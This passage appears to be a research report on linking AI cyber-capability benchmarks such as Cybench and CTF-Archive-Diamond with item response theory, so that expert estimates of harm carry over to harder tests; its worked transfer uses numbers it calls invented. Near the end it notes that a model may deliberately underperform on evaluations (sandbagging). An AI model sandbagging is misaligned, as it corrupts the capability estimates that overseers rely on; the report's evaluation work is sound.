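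The five benchmarks in ATLAS are ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All are old and easy by current standards. ARC dates from 2018 and HellaSwag from 2019, and *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, lists HellaSwag as saturated in 2023. None of the five requires a model to work with tools for hours, as a difficult hacking exercise can.

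Li and colleagues ranked models on easier and harder questions in the same subject, high-school and college chemistry. The two rankings correlated at 0.44 when based on raw scores and at 0.90 when based on abilities estimated with IRT. For two sets of elementary mathematics problems, the correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.74. IRT can thus reveal agreement that does not appear in raw scores, but the mathematics result shows that models may still rank differently on tests of similar subjects.

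Krumdick and colleagues predicted results across a much wider range of subjects, using 65 models, 163 tasks and a version of IRT with several abilities. After a new model had answered 16 items, they could predict its scores on 112 tasks it had not seen with an average error of just under seven percentage points. With 128 items, the error was still almost six points, so much of it probably comes from differences in the models' skills rather than from too few items. On Cybench, six points would be two or three tasks.

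The tasks were new only to the model being tested. Their difficulty estimates came from the results of 55 other models that had already attempted them, and an evaluator with a new successor benchmark would not have those results. The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and include the strongest current systems.

### Generating harder items on demand

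The projects above depend on someone publishing a new dataset. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which instead creates harder items when the existing ones are too easy for a model. The method covers four kinds of behaviour: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, following instructions with several constraints, and resisting pressure to agree with a user who is wrong.

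Each kind of behaviour has its own scale. Nine open-weight models, called the reference panel, attempt every candidate item 40 times. Wang and colleagues keep an item as an anchor if at least one of the nine passes it between 20% and 80% of the time, which leaves 183 to 416 anchors per scale. They estimate each anchor's difficulty with the one-parameter formula and keep it fixed when a new model takes a selection of the anchors.

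If the new model's ability lies outside the panel's range, a search program makes new items. The program starts with a plain request and adds features that make it harder, such as a limit on length. It keeps the combinations that the model passes about half the time. The panel then attempts these items, which places them on the old scale. Finally, the program re-estimates the new model's ability with the larger set of items.

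The anchors were fairly stable. When Wang and colleagues removed one panel model and recalculated the item difficulties, the typical difficulty changed by about 0.1 logits, and one in twenty changed by more than 0.34 to 0.52 logits, depending on the scale. The removed model's estimated ability never changed by more than 0.08 logits. But the difficulties changed 2.5 to 3.6 times as much as chance alone would explain, so the scale still depends on which models are in the panel.

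Placing models beyond the panel's range worked less well. The table shows four of the six cases in which Wang and colleagues completed the extension.

| Model and behaviour | Panel's range | All old anchors | All old anchors and new items | Selected old anchors and new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B, following instructions | −1.25 to 0.96 | 1.38 | 1.76 | 1.99 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, resisting pressure | −2.44 to 2.18 | 3.13 | 2.96 | 2.35 |
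| phi-4, refusing harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.19 | 2.26 | 2.80 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B, refusing harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 3.60 | 3.28 | 3.12 |

The estimates in the last two columns are based on the same new items, with only the number of old anchors changed. Their stated standard errors are at most 0.05, so they should nearly agree if all the items measured one ability, but they differ by as much as 0.6.

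One difficulty is that items made for a strong model must be calibrated with results from weaker ones. Falcon-H1R-7B has an ability of 3.60, so an item it passes half the time has a difficulty of 3.60. The best panel model, with an ability of 1.05, would pass that item about 7% of the time, or about three times in 40 attempts. A difficulty estimate from that model alone would have a standard error of 0.61 logits with 40 attempts and 0.19 with 400. Repeated attempts are therefore a practical way to link very hard tasks when few strong models are available, though they cannot correct for a model's peculiar strengths and weaknesses.

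### Whether generated items measure the same thing

The procedure doesn't guarantee that new items measure the same skill as the old ones. It uses the panel's results to place each new item on the scale, and it would place any item that some panel models pass and others fail, whatever skill the item requires.

The search can even favour items that do not belong on the scale, because it selects requests that one model often fails, and the failures may come from a quirk of that model. For a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the search collected items that test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The model passed these about half the time, but the scale fitted to all nine panel models predicted 83%. Across all models and behaviours, predicted and actual pass rates typically differed by 14 to 34 percentage points, whereas chance alone would produce a difference of about eight.

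Making an exercise harder can also change the skill it tests. Suppose a team extends a hacking exercise to 20 routine steps. An AI model that completes each step 95% of the time finishes the whole exercise 36% of the time. The model might also succeed 36% of the time on an exercise with a single step that requires an original idea. The one-parameter formula gives both exercises the same difficulty, but experts could reasonably judge their implications for malware very differently.

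A team can test for such changes by estimating each model's ability separately from the old anchors and the new items, then checking whether the estimates agree. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends factor analysis, which looks for the underlying abilities that best explain which items models solve together. If the new items form their own group, they probably measure something else. Neither test can detect an irrelevant influence that affects both old and new items, such as familiarity with the format, so subject experts still need to review the content.

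Asking language models to rate how hard items are is a poor substitute for running the items. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) asked several models to rate questions from a large reading and writing test. GPT-4.1's ratings agreed best with the measured difficulties, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect. All the models struggled with hard questions, and the newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as too easy. These results are also a reason to be cautious about the BountyBench ranking that SaferAI produced with the help of language models.

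### The same questions in other languages

Every planned link relies on what psychometricians call measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, give the formal condition, which dates from 1993:

F(X | ability, group) = F(X | ability)

F is the distribution of results X. Once ability is known, a test-taker's group should make no further difference to the results. Differential item functioning occurs when a single item violates this condition.

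In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested the condition on translated benchmarks, where only the language of the problems changed. About 100 AI models answered 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and a similar number of models answered 400 MMLU questions in seven languages.

Dhar and colleagues chose anchor questions for each language, taking the quarter whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They used these anchors to align each language's scale with the English one, which corrects for a language being harder overall. They then checked how far each remaining question had moved on that scale.

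| | Mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a significant shift | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average size of shift, in either direction | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

With 100 models, chance would produce an average difference of roughly 0.2 logits for a question of medium difficulty, so most of the movement is probably real. Swahili had the highest share of shifted questions on MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest in mathematics.

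These shifts indicate how many anchors a link needs. If they are independent and follow a bell curve, an average size of 1.14 logits corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.43. The average across anchors would then have a standard error of 0.64 logits with five anchors, 0.29 with 25, and 0.14 with 100. Removing the anchors that have clearly moved would reduce these errors.

Difficulty was still the most stable property. Across languages, rankings of the mathematics problems by difficulty agreed at 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with only 0.19 for rankings by discrimination, which is how sharply a problem separates models. Stored discriminations may therefore be a poor basis for a link, even when the items differ in discrimination.

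Translating a task probably affects its difficulty more than reusing it unaltered does, and all the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The anchors were also chosen from the same data used to judge the other questions, so they may be less stable than they look. Even so, the study gives a direct reason not to assume that a task keeps its difficulty because its content is unchanged.

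### What can go wrong with anchors in AI

Schools can keep unused questions secret, but many AI benchmarks publish their tasks, and solutions to hacking exercises often appear online after a competition. If a new model was trained on all of them, a drift check will not detect this.

Secret anchors can expose such a leak. Suppose older models score equally well on 50 public tasks and 50 secret ones of the same kind, and a new model scores 90% on the public tasks and 80% on the secret ones. The difference is 0.81 logits, but with so few tasks, the gap in percentage points is only 1.4 times its standard error. The team would need more tasks, or the same pattern in several new models, before concluding that the public tasks had leaked.

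Training on similar tasks is harder to detect, because it can make the secret anchors easier too. A developer might train a model on thousands of newly made capture-the-flag exercises. The model would get better at such exercises, so the link between two benchmarks of this type could remain accurate. But the link between scores and harm might become inaccurate, because the experts imagined a model whose score reflected a wider range of skills. Including some tasks in an unfamiliar format would help reveal such narrow training.

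Better agent software can also raise a model's estimated ability. Part of that gain may matter for risk, because attackers can use better software too. To separate the software's effect from the model's, the team has to run the same models with both versions of the software, as METR did.

The shared models can change too. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. An evaluator who ran "GPT-4" on one benchmark in March and on another in June, to connect the two, would in effect have used two different models. Evaluators can avoid this by using downloaded copies of open-weight models.

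Finally, new models may solve every anchor. *The Price of Intelligence* also uses whole benchmarks as anchors, and several have reached their ceilings, including OTIS Mock AIME, which came out in December 2024 and saturated in 2026. Such anchors still help to place weaker models but are little help in placing new ones. For a model with an ability of 3, the standard error is 1.05 logits with 20 anchors of difficulty 0 and 0.50 logits with 20 anchors of difficulty 2.

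### A design for a successor benchmark

Together, these studies support linking a dangerous-capability benchmark to its successor while several models still score between about 10% and 90% on the old one, using both shared tasks and shared models. Researchers can use the shared tasks to detect changes in the models or the software, and the shared models to detect changes in the tasks.

The anchors should cover the old benchmark's whole range of difficulty, with extra ones near the top. They should include the tasks that experts judged, because the harm probabilities apply to those tasks. Every task in a small benchmark such as Cybench could be used as an anchor. If the difficulty of its tasks shifted as much as that of the translated mathematics problems did, 40 anchors would give a standard error of about 0.23 logits, compared with 0.64 for only the five tasks in the malware table. Some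 anchors should be secret from the beginning, since nobody can make a published task secret again.

Costa recommends choosing the shared models from across the range of earlier scores and from different model families. Lin and Lensenmayer (2026), in *JP-TL-Bench*, give a working example from Japanese–English translation. They picked 20 of almost 200 models, with success rates spaced fairly evenly from about 2% to 96%, and they compare every new model with these 20. A hacking benchmark would need a somewhat larger panel to estimate the slope precisely, preferably of open-weight models, and the weaker models would need many attempts at the hardest tasks.

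Testing thirty models on 100 tasks, with ten attempts at each, takes 30,000 runs, which could be expensive. Krumdick and colleagues reduced the number of tokens needed for a given accuracy by 85% by choosing items that give the most information for their cost. For hacking tasks, this method could leave out long exercises, which are expensive to run but may also be the most relevant to real attacks. A team could use the method within each type of task but reserve a fixed share of the test for long tasks.

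The new tasks should overlap in difficulty with the hardest old ones, so that the team can compare abilities estimated from each set. A sensible order is to calibrate the two benchmarks separately, remove anchors that have drifted, and then hold the old values fixed. Generated tasks should go through the same checks as other tasks, plus a review by people who know how attacks work.

Each release of the scale also needs a version number, and the harm table should name the version it uses. Lin and Lensenmayer allow corrections to their anchor set within a major version, but don't treat scores from different major versions as directly comparable. For a harm table, a new major version would require a new link, and the experts would need to review their probabilities if the new tasks called for different skills.

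## Carrying the Cybench probabilities onto a harder cyber benchmark

No published study seems to have used a statistical link to move elicited harm probabilities from one AI benchmark to another. The closest is *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which proposes danger thresholds that all AI companies would share. It rejects Cybench as saturated, with top scores of about 93%, and replaces it with The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the UK and US institutes also used to test Kimi K3.

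Anterola and colleagues then estimated the probability that a criminal group would succeed. They took a value for each phase of the attack from SaferAI's scenario of ransomware against a small or medium-sized company, and the values multiply to 8.4%. No scale connects the old benchmarks to the new one, and the phases that matter most differ. AI helps most with getting into the network and running code there in SaferAI's scenario, while on The Last Ones, AI models get stuck mainly when moving between machines and taking data out. Varying the values for those last two phases within plausible limits gives a probability between 5% and 12%. Anterola and colleagues call the result a placeholder until experts have judged the new scenario.

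To estimate total harm, they instead used the share of attempts in which a model completed the simulated attack, which was two in ten for GPT-5.5 and six in ten for Claude Mythos Preview. This method doesn't require a link between benchmarks, but it treats success in a simulation as success against a real company. UK AISI and CAISI point out that the simulated network has no active defenders and that models aren't penalized for setting off alarms.

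A transfer through an ability scale can therefore only be shown with a constructed example. The benchmarks below are real, but the numbers in the worked transfer are invented.

### A successor and the models that could join it to Cybench

CTF-Archive-Diamond is the most natural successor to Cybench. CAISI took its 285 exercises from a cybersecurity platform developed by Arizona State University. Both benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag exercises, so switching to this one should change the skill being measured less than switching to a whole simulated attack would. The first four published scores run from 32% to 71%, which leaves room to measure both weaker and stronger models. But the pilot's sceptical experts doubted that capture-the-flag exercises reveal much about real malware, and harder exercises would not resolve that doubt.

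The published scores are not enough to link the two benchmarks. CAISI published Cybench scores for seven models in December 2025, but none of those models appears in its first table for CTF-Archive-Diamond, from May 2026. Claude Mythos Preview has been tested on both benchmarks, but it cannot serve as a link because its score on a subset of Cybench was perfect.

CAISI probably has the results it would need, since its hacking scale includes both benchmarks. Other evaluators could start with the five open-weight models in the December table, whose Cybench scores range from 17% to 50%. They would have to run these models on CTF-Archive-Diamond, and enough of the models would have to solve at least a tenth of it. If the weaker ones solve almost nothing, the evaluators could instead start from the harder benchmark and run GPT-5.4 mini on Cybench.

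Tasks that appear in both benchmarks would help too. CAISI's description does not list the 285 exercises, so it is unclear whether any are also in Cybench. The simplest fix is to run all the Cybench tasks alongside the new ones, with the same agent software and budget.

The tasks that the experts judged need difficulty estimates. The original Cybench tests cannot provide most of them, because four of the pilot's five tasks were never solved by a model working without guidance. Results from newer models can supply rough estimates for these tasks. If two models each attempt Frog WAF, the hardest of the five, ten times and have a 30% chance of success on each attempt, the standard error of its difficulty is about 0.49 logits. An error of that size could reverse the estimated order of Frog WAF and Just Another Pickle Jail, the next hardest task, for which the experts' average estimate was ten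 percentage points lower.

### From a task to an ability

To put the experts' estimates on an ability scale, the evaluator has to decide what ability each imagined AI model has.

By SaferAI's later definition, the model solves the named task more than nine times in ten. A 90% chance of success requires an ability of ln 9, or 2.20 logits, above the task's difficulty. Here are three invented tasks with invented estimates:

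| Hardest task the model can solve | Difficulty | Ability needed for 90% success | Experts' probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2.2 | 0 | 30% |
| Medium | −1.2 | 1 | 40% |
| Hard | −0.2 | 2 | 52% |

The table ends at an ability of 2. If the experts had instead imagined a model that solves the named task half the time, the ability in every row would be 2.2 logits lower. A model with an ability of 1 would then be above the last row, so its probability would be at least 52%, assuming that probability never falls as ability rises. Under the stricter definition, the same model gets 40%. The pilot did not settle which definition applies, so its answers are compatible with either placement.

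No single ability fits even the stricter definition, because it also requires the model to mostly fail at anything harder. Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks spread evenly between −3 and 3 logits, and the experts judge the task in the middle. A model that solved every task up to that one and none of the harder ones would score 50%. But a model with a 90% chance of solving the middle task has an ability of about 2.2, and the formula predicts a score of 81%. An evaluator could run the transfer once with the ability implied by the 90% rule and once with the ability implied by the 50% score, and report both results.

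All this assumes that the experts' judgements about tasks can be read as judgements about levels of ability. The evaluator can test this by showing experts pairs of tasks with the same estimated difficulty and checking that they give similar probabilities. The pilot's answers for Unbreakable suggest that some pairs will fail this test, and its experts also asked whether the task they were shown was typical of others with the same solve time. If the probabilities for such pairs differ by ten percentage points, the table has an error of about that size before any linking.

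### Linking the successor

Suppose three AI models have taken both benchmarks. Their results on the old one give their abilities, and subtracting the log-odds of each model's score on the successor gives the successor's difficulty:

difficulty = θ − ln(score / (1 − score))

| AI model | Ability from the old benchmark | Score on the successor | Implied difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 10% | 3.40 |
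| B | 1.8 | 17% | 3.39 |
| C | 2.4 | 27% | 3.39 |

The three models agree, although they differ in strength, so the two scales appear to have the same unit. The link is

successor score = σ(θ − 3.4)

with σ as in Epoch's formula. An ability of 2, where the experts' table ends, corresponds to a score of about 20% on the successor. Four-fifths of the new benchmark's range therefore lies above anything the experts considered.

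The formula treats all the successor's tasks as equally hard, so it overestimates ability when scores are low. If half the tasks had a difficulty of 1.4 and the other half 5.4, the average would still be 3.4, but a score of 20% would mean an ability of 0.95. The probability of harm would be about 40% instead of 52%. Task difficulties in real benchmarks vary at least this much, so an actual transfer should use results on individual tasks.

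### Reading off the probability

Reversing the formula converts a score on the successor into an ability:

θ = 3.4 + ln(score / (1 − score))

Up to an ability of 2, the evaluator only has to interpolate between the experts' estimates. A straight line through the log-odds of harm is convenient because it keeps every probability between 0% and 100%. The log-odds of the three estimates are −0.85, −0.41 and 0.08, so a model halfway between the last two rows gets a 46% probability of harm.

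Above an ability of 2, there are no further probabilities to interpolate between. The probability might stay at 52%, or its log-odds might keep rising at their average rate so far, 0.46 per unit of ability.

| Score on the successor | Ability | If harm levels off | If log-odds keep rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.0 | 40% | 40% |
| 13% | 1.5 | 46% | 46% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 52% | 52% |
| 35% | 2.8 | 52% | 61% |
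| 50% | 3.4 | 52% | 67% |
| 90% | 5.6 | 52% | 85% |

A model that solves half the successor's tasks therefore has a probability of 52% on one curve and 67% on the other. For a model that solves 90%, the curves are 33 percentage points apart.

### Averaging over uncertainty in ability

The ability in the table is an estimate with several sources of error. With 285 equally difficult tasks and a score of 50%, measurement alone gives a standard error of 0.12 logits. A mismatch between the model's skills and those of the models used for the link probably adds a larger error. CAISI's scores on ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond give a rough estimate of its size. The gap between the two benchmarks varied across four AI models with a standard deviation of 0.42 logits. If the gap between Cybench and CTF-Archive-Diamond varied as much, a link through five models would have a standard error of 0.19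 logits. Combining the three errors gives about 0.5 logits.

To allow for this, the evaluator looks up the probability at several plausible abilities and averages the results. For a model estimated at 2.0, the evaluator might use 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6 as equally likely abilities, which have a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the probability of harm levels off, the three probabilities are 45%, 52% and 52%, and they average 50%. If the log-odds keep rising, they are 45%, 52% and 59%, and they average 52%, the same as the probability at 2.0.

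The averaging hardly changes the answer here, but it matters more when the table contains a sudden rise, as the pilot's table does between Unbreakable and Frog WAF.

The evaluator should do this separately for each expert and average the experts only at the end, if at all. In the pilot, estimates from the group that took the exercises seriously rose from 28% for the easiest task to 72% for the hardest, while the sceptical group's rose from 27% to 38%. If a new model is beyond the last row by half the distance between the first and last rows, and the log-odds in each group keep rising at the same pace, the estimates become 87% and 44%. The gap between the groups grows from 34 percentage points to 43, and a single curve through the averages would hide this growth. In Murray and colleagues' later ransomware study, the human experts' estimates also spread further apart as the tasks became harder.

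### Beyond the last row

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* envisages turning the experts' estimates into a continuous function by interpolation and extrapolation. Extrapolation requires choosing a curve, and in the invented example that choice matters more than a moderate error in the link. Suppose true distances above an ability of 2 are 20% larger than the link estimates. A model placed at 3.4 then belongs at 3.68. Its probability is 70% instead of 67% if the log-odds keep rising, and still 52% if harm levels off. The error in the link therefore changes the probability by at most three percentage points, compared with 15 for the choice of curve.

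Better linking data cannot show which curve is right, because both curves pass through all the experts' estimates and predict the same score on the successor for every model. Results from a thousand more AI models would place each model more precisely on the scale, but would contain no information about what criminals could do with a model at 3.4.

The experts' reasons in the pilot point in both directions. One who gave low estimates said that "building LLM tools is still hard", which suggests that better puzzle-solving would add little while that obstacle remains. One who gave high estimates thought that methods like those in Frog WAF might well appear in a very damaging computer worm. Harm could also level off and then jump once AI models could build the necessary tools themselves, and neither curve in the example allows for that.

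Without evidence about the curve, a lower bound is the most defensible claim. If a more capable model never helps attackers less than a weaker one, a model with an ability of 3.4 has a probability of at least 52%. That may be enough for a company that had promised stronger safeguards at 50%. It would not need to know whether the true figure was 52% or 67%, although it would still need to trust the experts' last estimate. If the threshold were 60%, the decision would depend on the choice of curve.

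Evidence about actual harm could narrow the range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes registering predictions before uplift studies and comparing them with the results. It also suggests checking data from companies that track attacks. In one scenario, SaferAI predicts a substantial increase in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI models saturate BountyBench, large enough for such companies to notice. But attacks and AI capabilities are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute a rise in attacks to a particular level of capability.

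### When equal abilities mean unequal harm

The transfer assumes that the benchmark matters for harm only through ability:

P(harm | ability, benchmark, tasks solved) = P(harm | ability)

This resembles the condition for measurement invariance, with harm in place of test results. It means that once the evaluator knows a model's ability, the probability of harm doesn't depend on which benchmark produced the estimate or which tasks the model solved.

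Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench show how this can fail. The model scored 32%, but UK AISI and CAISI report that it never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. Kimi K3 earned its score through partial progress, while another model could score 32% by completing 13 exploits and failing at the rest. Attackers would probably value the second model more. The lack of finished exploits does not make Kimi K3 harmless, though, since it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts.

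A direct test would be to show the experts descriptions of two models that have equal ability but solved different tasks, and ask for a probability for each. If the experts consistently give the two models different probabilities, the table needs more than one measure of ability.

Defences can also change while ability stays the same. The pilot's experts gave their answers in early 2025, and a company protected by newer AI tools may be harder to attack. Anterola and colleagues leave such improvements out of their main estimate, in which public access to a model at the level of Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion of harm a year. If better defences prevented half the additional harm from phishing, email fraud and common malware, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. The team chose its own inputs for illustration, so the amounts mean little, but a drop of more than a third shows how quickly an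 old harm table could become outdated, even with a perfect link between the benchmarks.

### The same skill on both tests

A link through ability also requires the old and new benchmarks to measure the same skill. As with generated items, an evaluator can test this by comparing each shared model's abilities on the two sets of tasks.

The risk would be greater if The Last Ones were the successor. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive-Diamond, but it finished the whole attack on the simulated network in two of ten attempts, while Mythos Preview finished it in six. Both models completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Ten attempts each are too few to rule out chance, since a difference this large in finished attacks would arise about 17% of the time if the models were equally good. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that the two kinds of test rank models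 alike.

### Model families and agent set-ups

The link also has to be the same for all the models the evaluator applies it to. The evaluator can check this by calculating the link separately for each developer and each agent program. In the invented example, suppose the successor's estimated difficulty is 3.4 based on one family of models and 4.3 based on another, a difference like the one between GPT-5.5 and the Anthropic models in CAISI's hacking scores. If the log-odds of harm keep rising, a score of 50% means a 67% probability of harm with the first link and 76% with the second.

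If the new model's family is known and has enough older models to calculate a separate link, the evaluator can use that link. A model from a new developer has no older models in its family, so its range of plausible abilities should cover the estimates from the links for all known families.

Agent software needs the same check. An estimated ability describes a model together with its software, so the experts' table must refer to the same kind of combination. But the pilot told participants only that the group could use the model in any way it liked.

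### Equal effort on both benchmarks

The military applicants who didn't try hard on a NAEP test made the link between it and their other test misleading. An AI model may likewise perform below its ability because it refuses a request, has too small a token budget or deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). Switching off a model's outer safeguards reduces refusals, but choosing a large enough budget is harder. Anterola and colleagues cite an earlier study of The Last Ones in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An evaluator can check whether budgets were too small by repeating both benchmarks with larger ones and comparing how much the scores rise.

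The direction of the error depends on which models have too small a budget. Suppose a new model could solve half the successor's tasks but solves only 35% because its budget is too small. Its estimated ability falls from 3.4 to 2.8, and if the log-odds of harm keep rising with ability, its estimated probability of harm falls from 67% to 61%. If instead the shared models had too small a budget on the successor, the successor would look harder than it is. The evaluator would then overestimate both the ability of a new model with a generous budget and its probability of harm.

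Deliberate underperformance is an especially difficult problem because more attempts with the same model may produce the same low score. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that if a risk model explicitly included the uncertainty about whether evaluators had brought out an AI model's full ability, that uncertainty would outweigh all the others. The standard error of 0.5 in the worked example does not include this uncertainty.

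### Aligning tasks by human solve time

An evaluator could compare tasks by how long people take to solve them, instead of linking the benchmarks through AI models. The pilot already plotted its probabilities against solve time. A task from the harder benchmark that took the fastest team four hours would then get about the same probability as Just Another Pickle Jail, which took its fastest team 244 minutes.

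This method doesn't require any AI model to be tested on both benchmarks, so it works even when every model scores near 0% on the new one. Solve time also roughly tracks how hard tasks are for models. A joint US and UK test covered five models from 2024. Of the 14 Cybench tasks with solve times up to 32 minutes, each model solved at least 11 on every attempt, but the models solved only a few of the longer tasks.

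But the answer depends on whose solve time the evaluator uses. In the pilot, the average estimate rises from 28% for a 7-minute task to 58% for Frog WAF, which takes 330 minutes. That is an increase of 0.23 in log-odds for each doubling of the solve time. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, nearly two doublings beyond Frog WAF. Extending the trend gives 68% for a model that completes the whole attack reliably. However, Cybench's times come from the fastest team in a competition. If such a team could finish The Last Ones in five hours, the estimate for the same model would be just below 58%.

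The method also has practical limits. BountyBench has no solve times, and CAISI's description of CTF-Archive-Diamond mentions none. Human solve time is an uneven guide to how hard a task is for AI. Evaluators would also still have to extrapolate, because a 20-hour task is beyond the experts' last row. Solve times are most useful as a check on the ability scale. If the two place a model two rows apart, the evaluator should find out why before using either result.

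### Asking experts about both benchmarks

The other option is to ask the experts again, this time about tasks from the successor. If they see some of the old tasks in the same session, comparing their answers with those from the first study also shows whether their standards have changed. The old tasks act as anchor items for the experts instead of for the AI models.

Suppose the original panel gave 52% for the hardest old task, and a new panel gives 45% for that task and 60% for one from the successor benchmark. The new panel's log-odds for the old task are 0.28 lower. If its members are simply more sceptical, adding 0.28 to the log-odds of their 60% makes it comparable with the original panel's estimates and raises it to about 67%. If they gave a lower answer because companies now have better defences, the evaluator should keep the 60% and lower the old estimates instead. As with a school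 anchor question that has become easier, the evaluator cannot tell from the numbers alone which correction is right, so the experts need to explain their answers.

Some of the pilot's experts felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task, and mixing old and new tasks in random order should reduce this tendency. Hiding which benchmark a task comes from would also keep the experts from giving higher probabilities just because a benchmark is known to be harder.

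This approach replaces extrapolation with a judgement about the harder tasks, and it can account for new defences and a changed mix of skills. The main obstacles are recruiting experts and the time they need. For the nine-expert ransomware study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 people, and the work took participants weeks or months. Two old and three new tasks for each of the ten parameters would again require 50 sets of estimates from every expert. A single step would take much less time. At the malware pilot's pace, five tasks would take little more than an hour, although the pilot's participants had little time to think.

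Simulated experts are a doubtful way to save money here. In the ransomware study, they predicted less total risk than the human experts, and the gap widened as the tasks became harder. They also expressed less uncertainty, especially about the most capable AI models. They are therefore least reliable as substitutes for human experts at the top of the scale, where the old table has no entries.

The evaluator can still use the ability scale to reduce the work, by choosing which successor tasks to show the experts. In the invented example, a model with an ability of 3 has a 90% chance of solving a task with a difficulty of 0.8, and a model with an ability of 4 has the same chance on a task with a difficulty of 1.8. A real successor has tasks of varying difficulty, so the evaluator could pick one near each of these values and add the hardest old task, whose difficulty of −0.2 corresponds to an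 ability of 2. If the experts again gave 52% for the old task, answers of about 52% for both new tasks would support the flat curve. Answers near 63% and 73% for the new tasks would support the rising curve.
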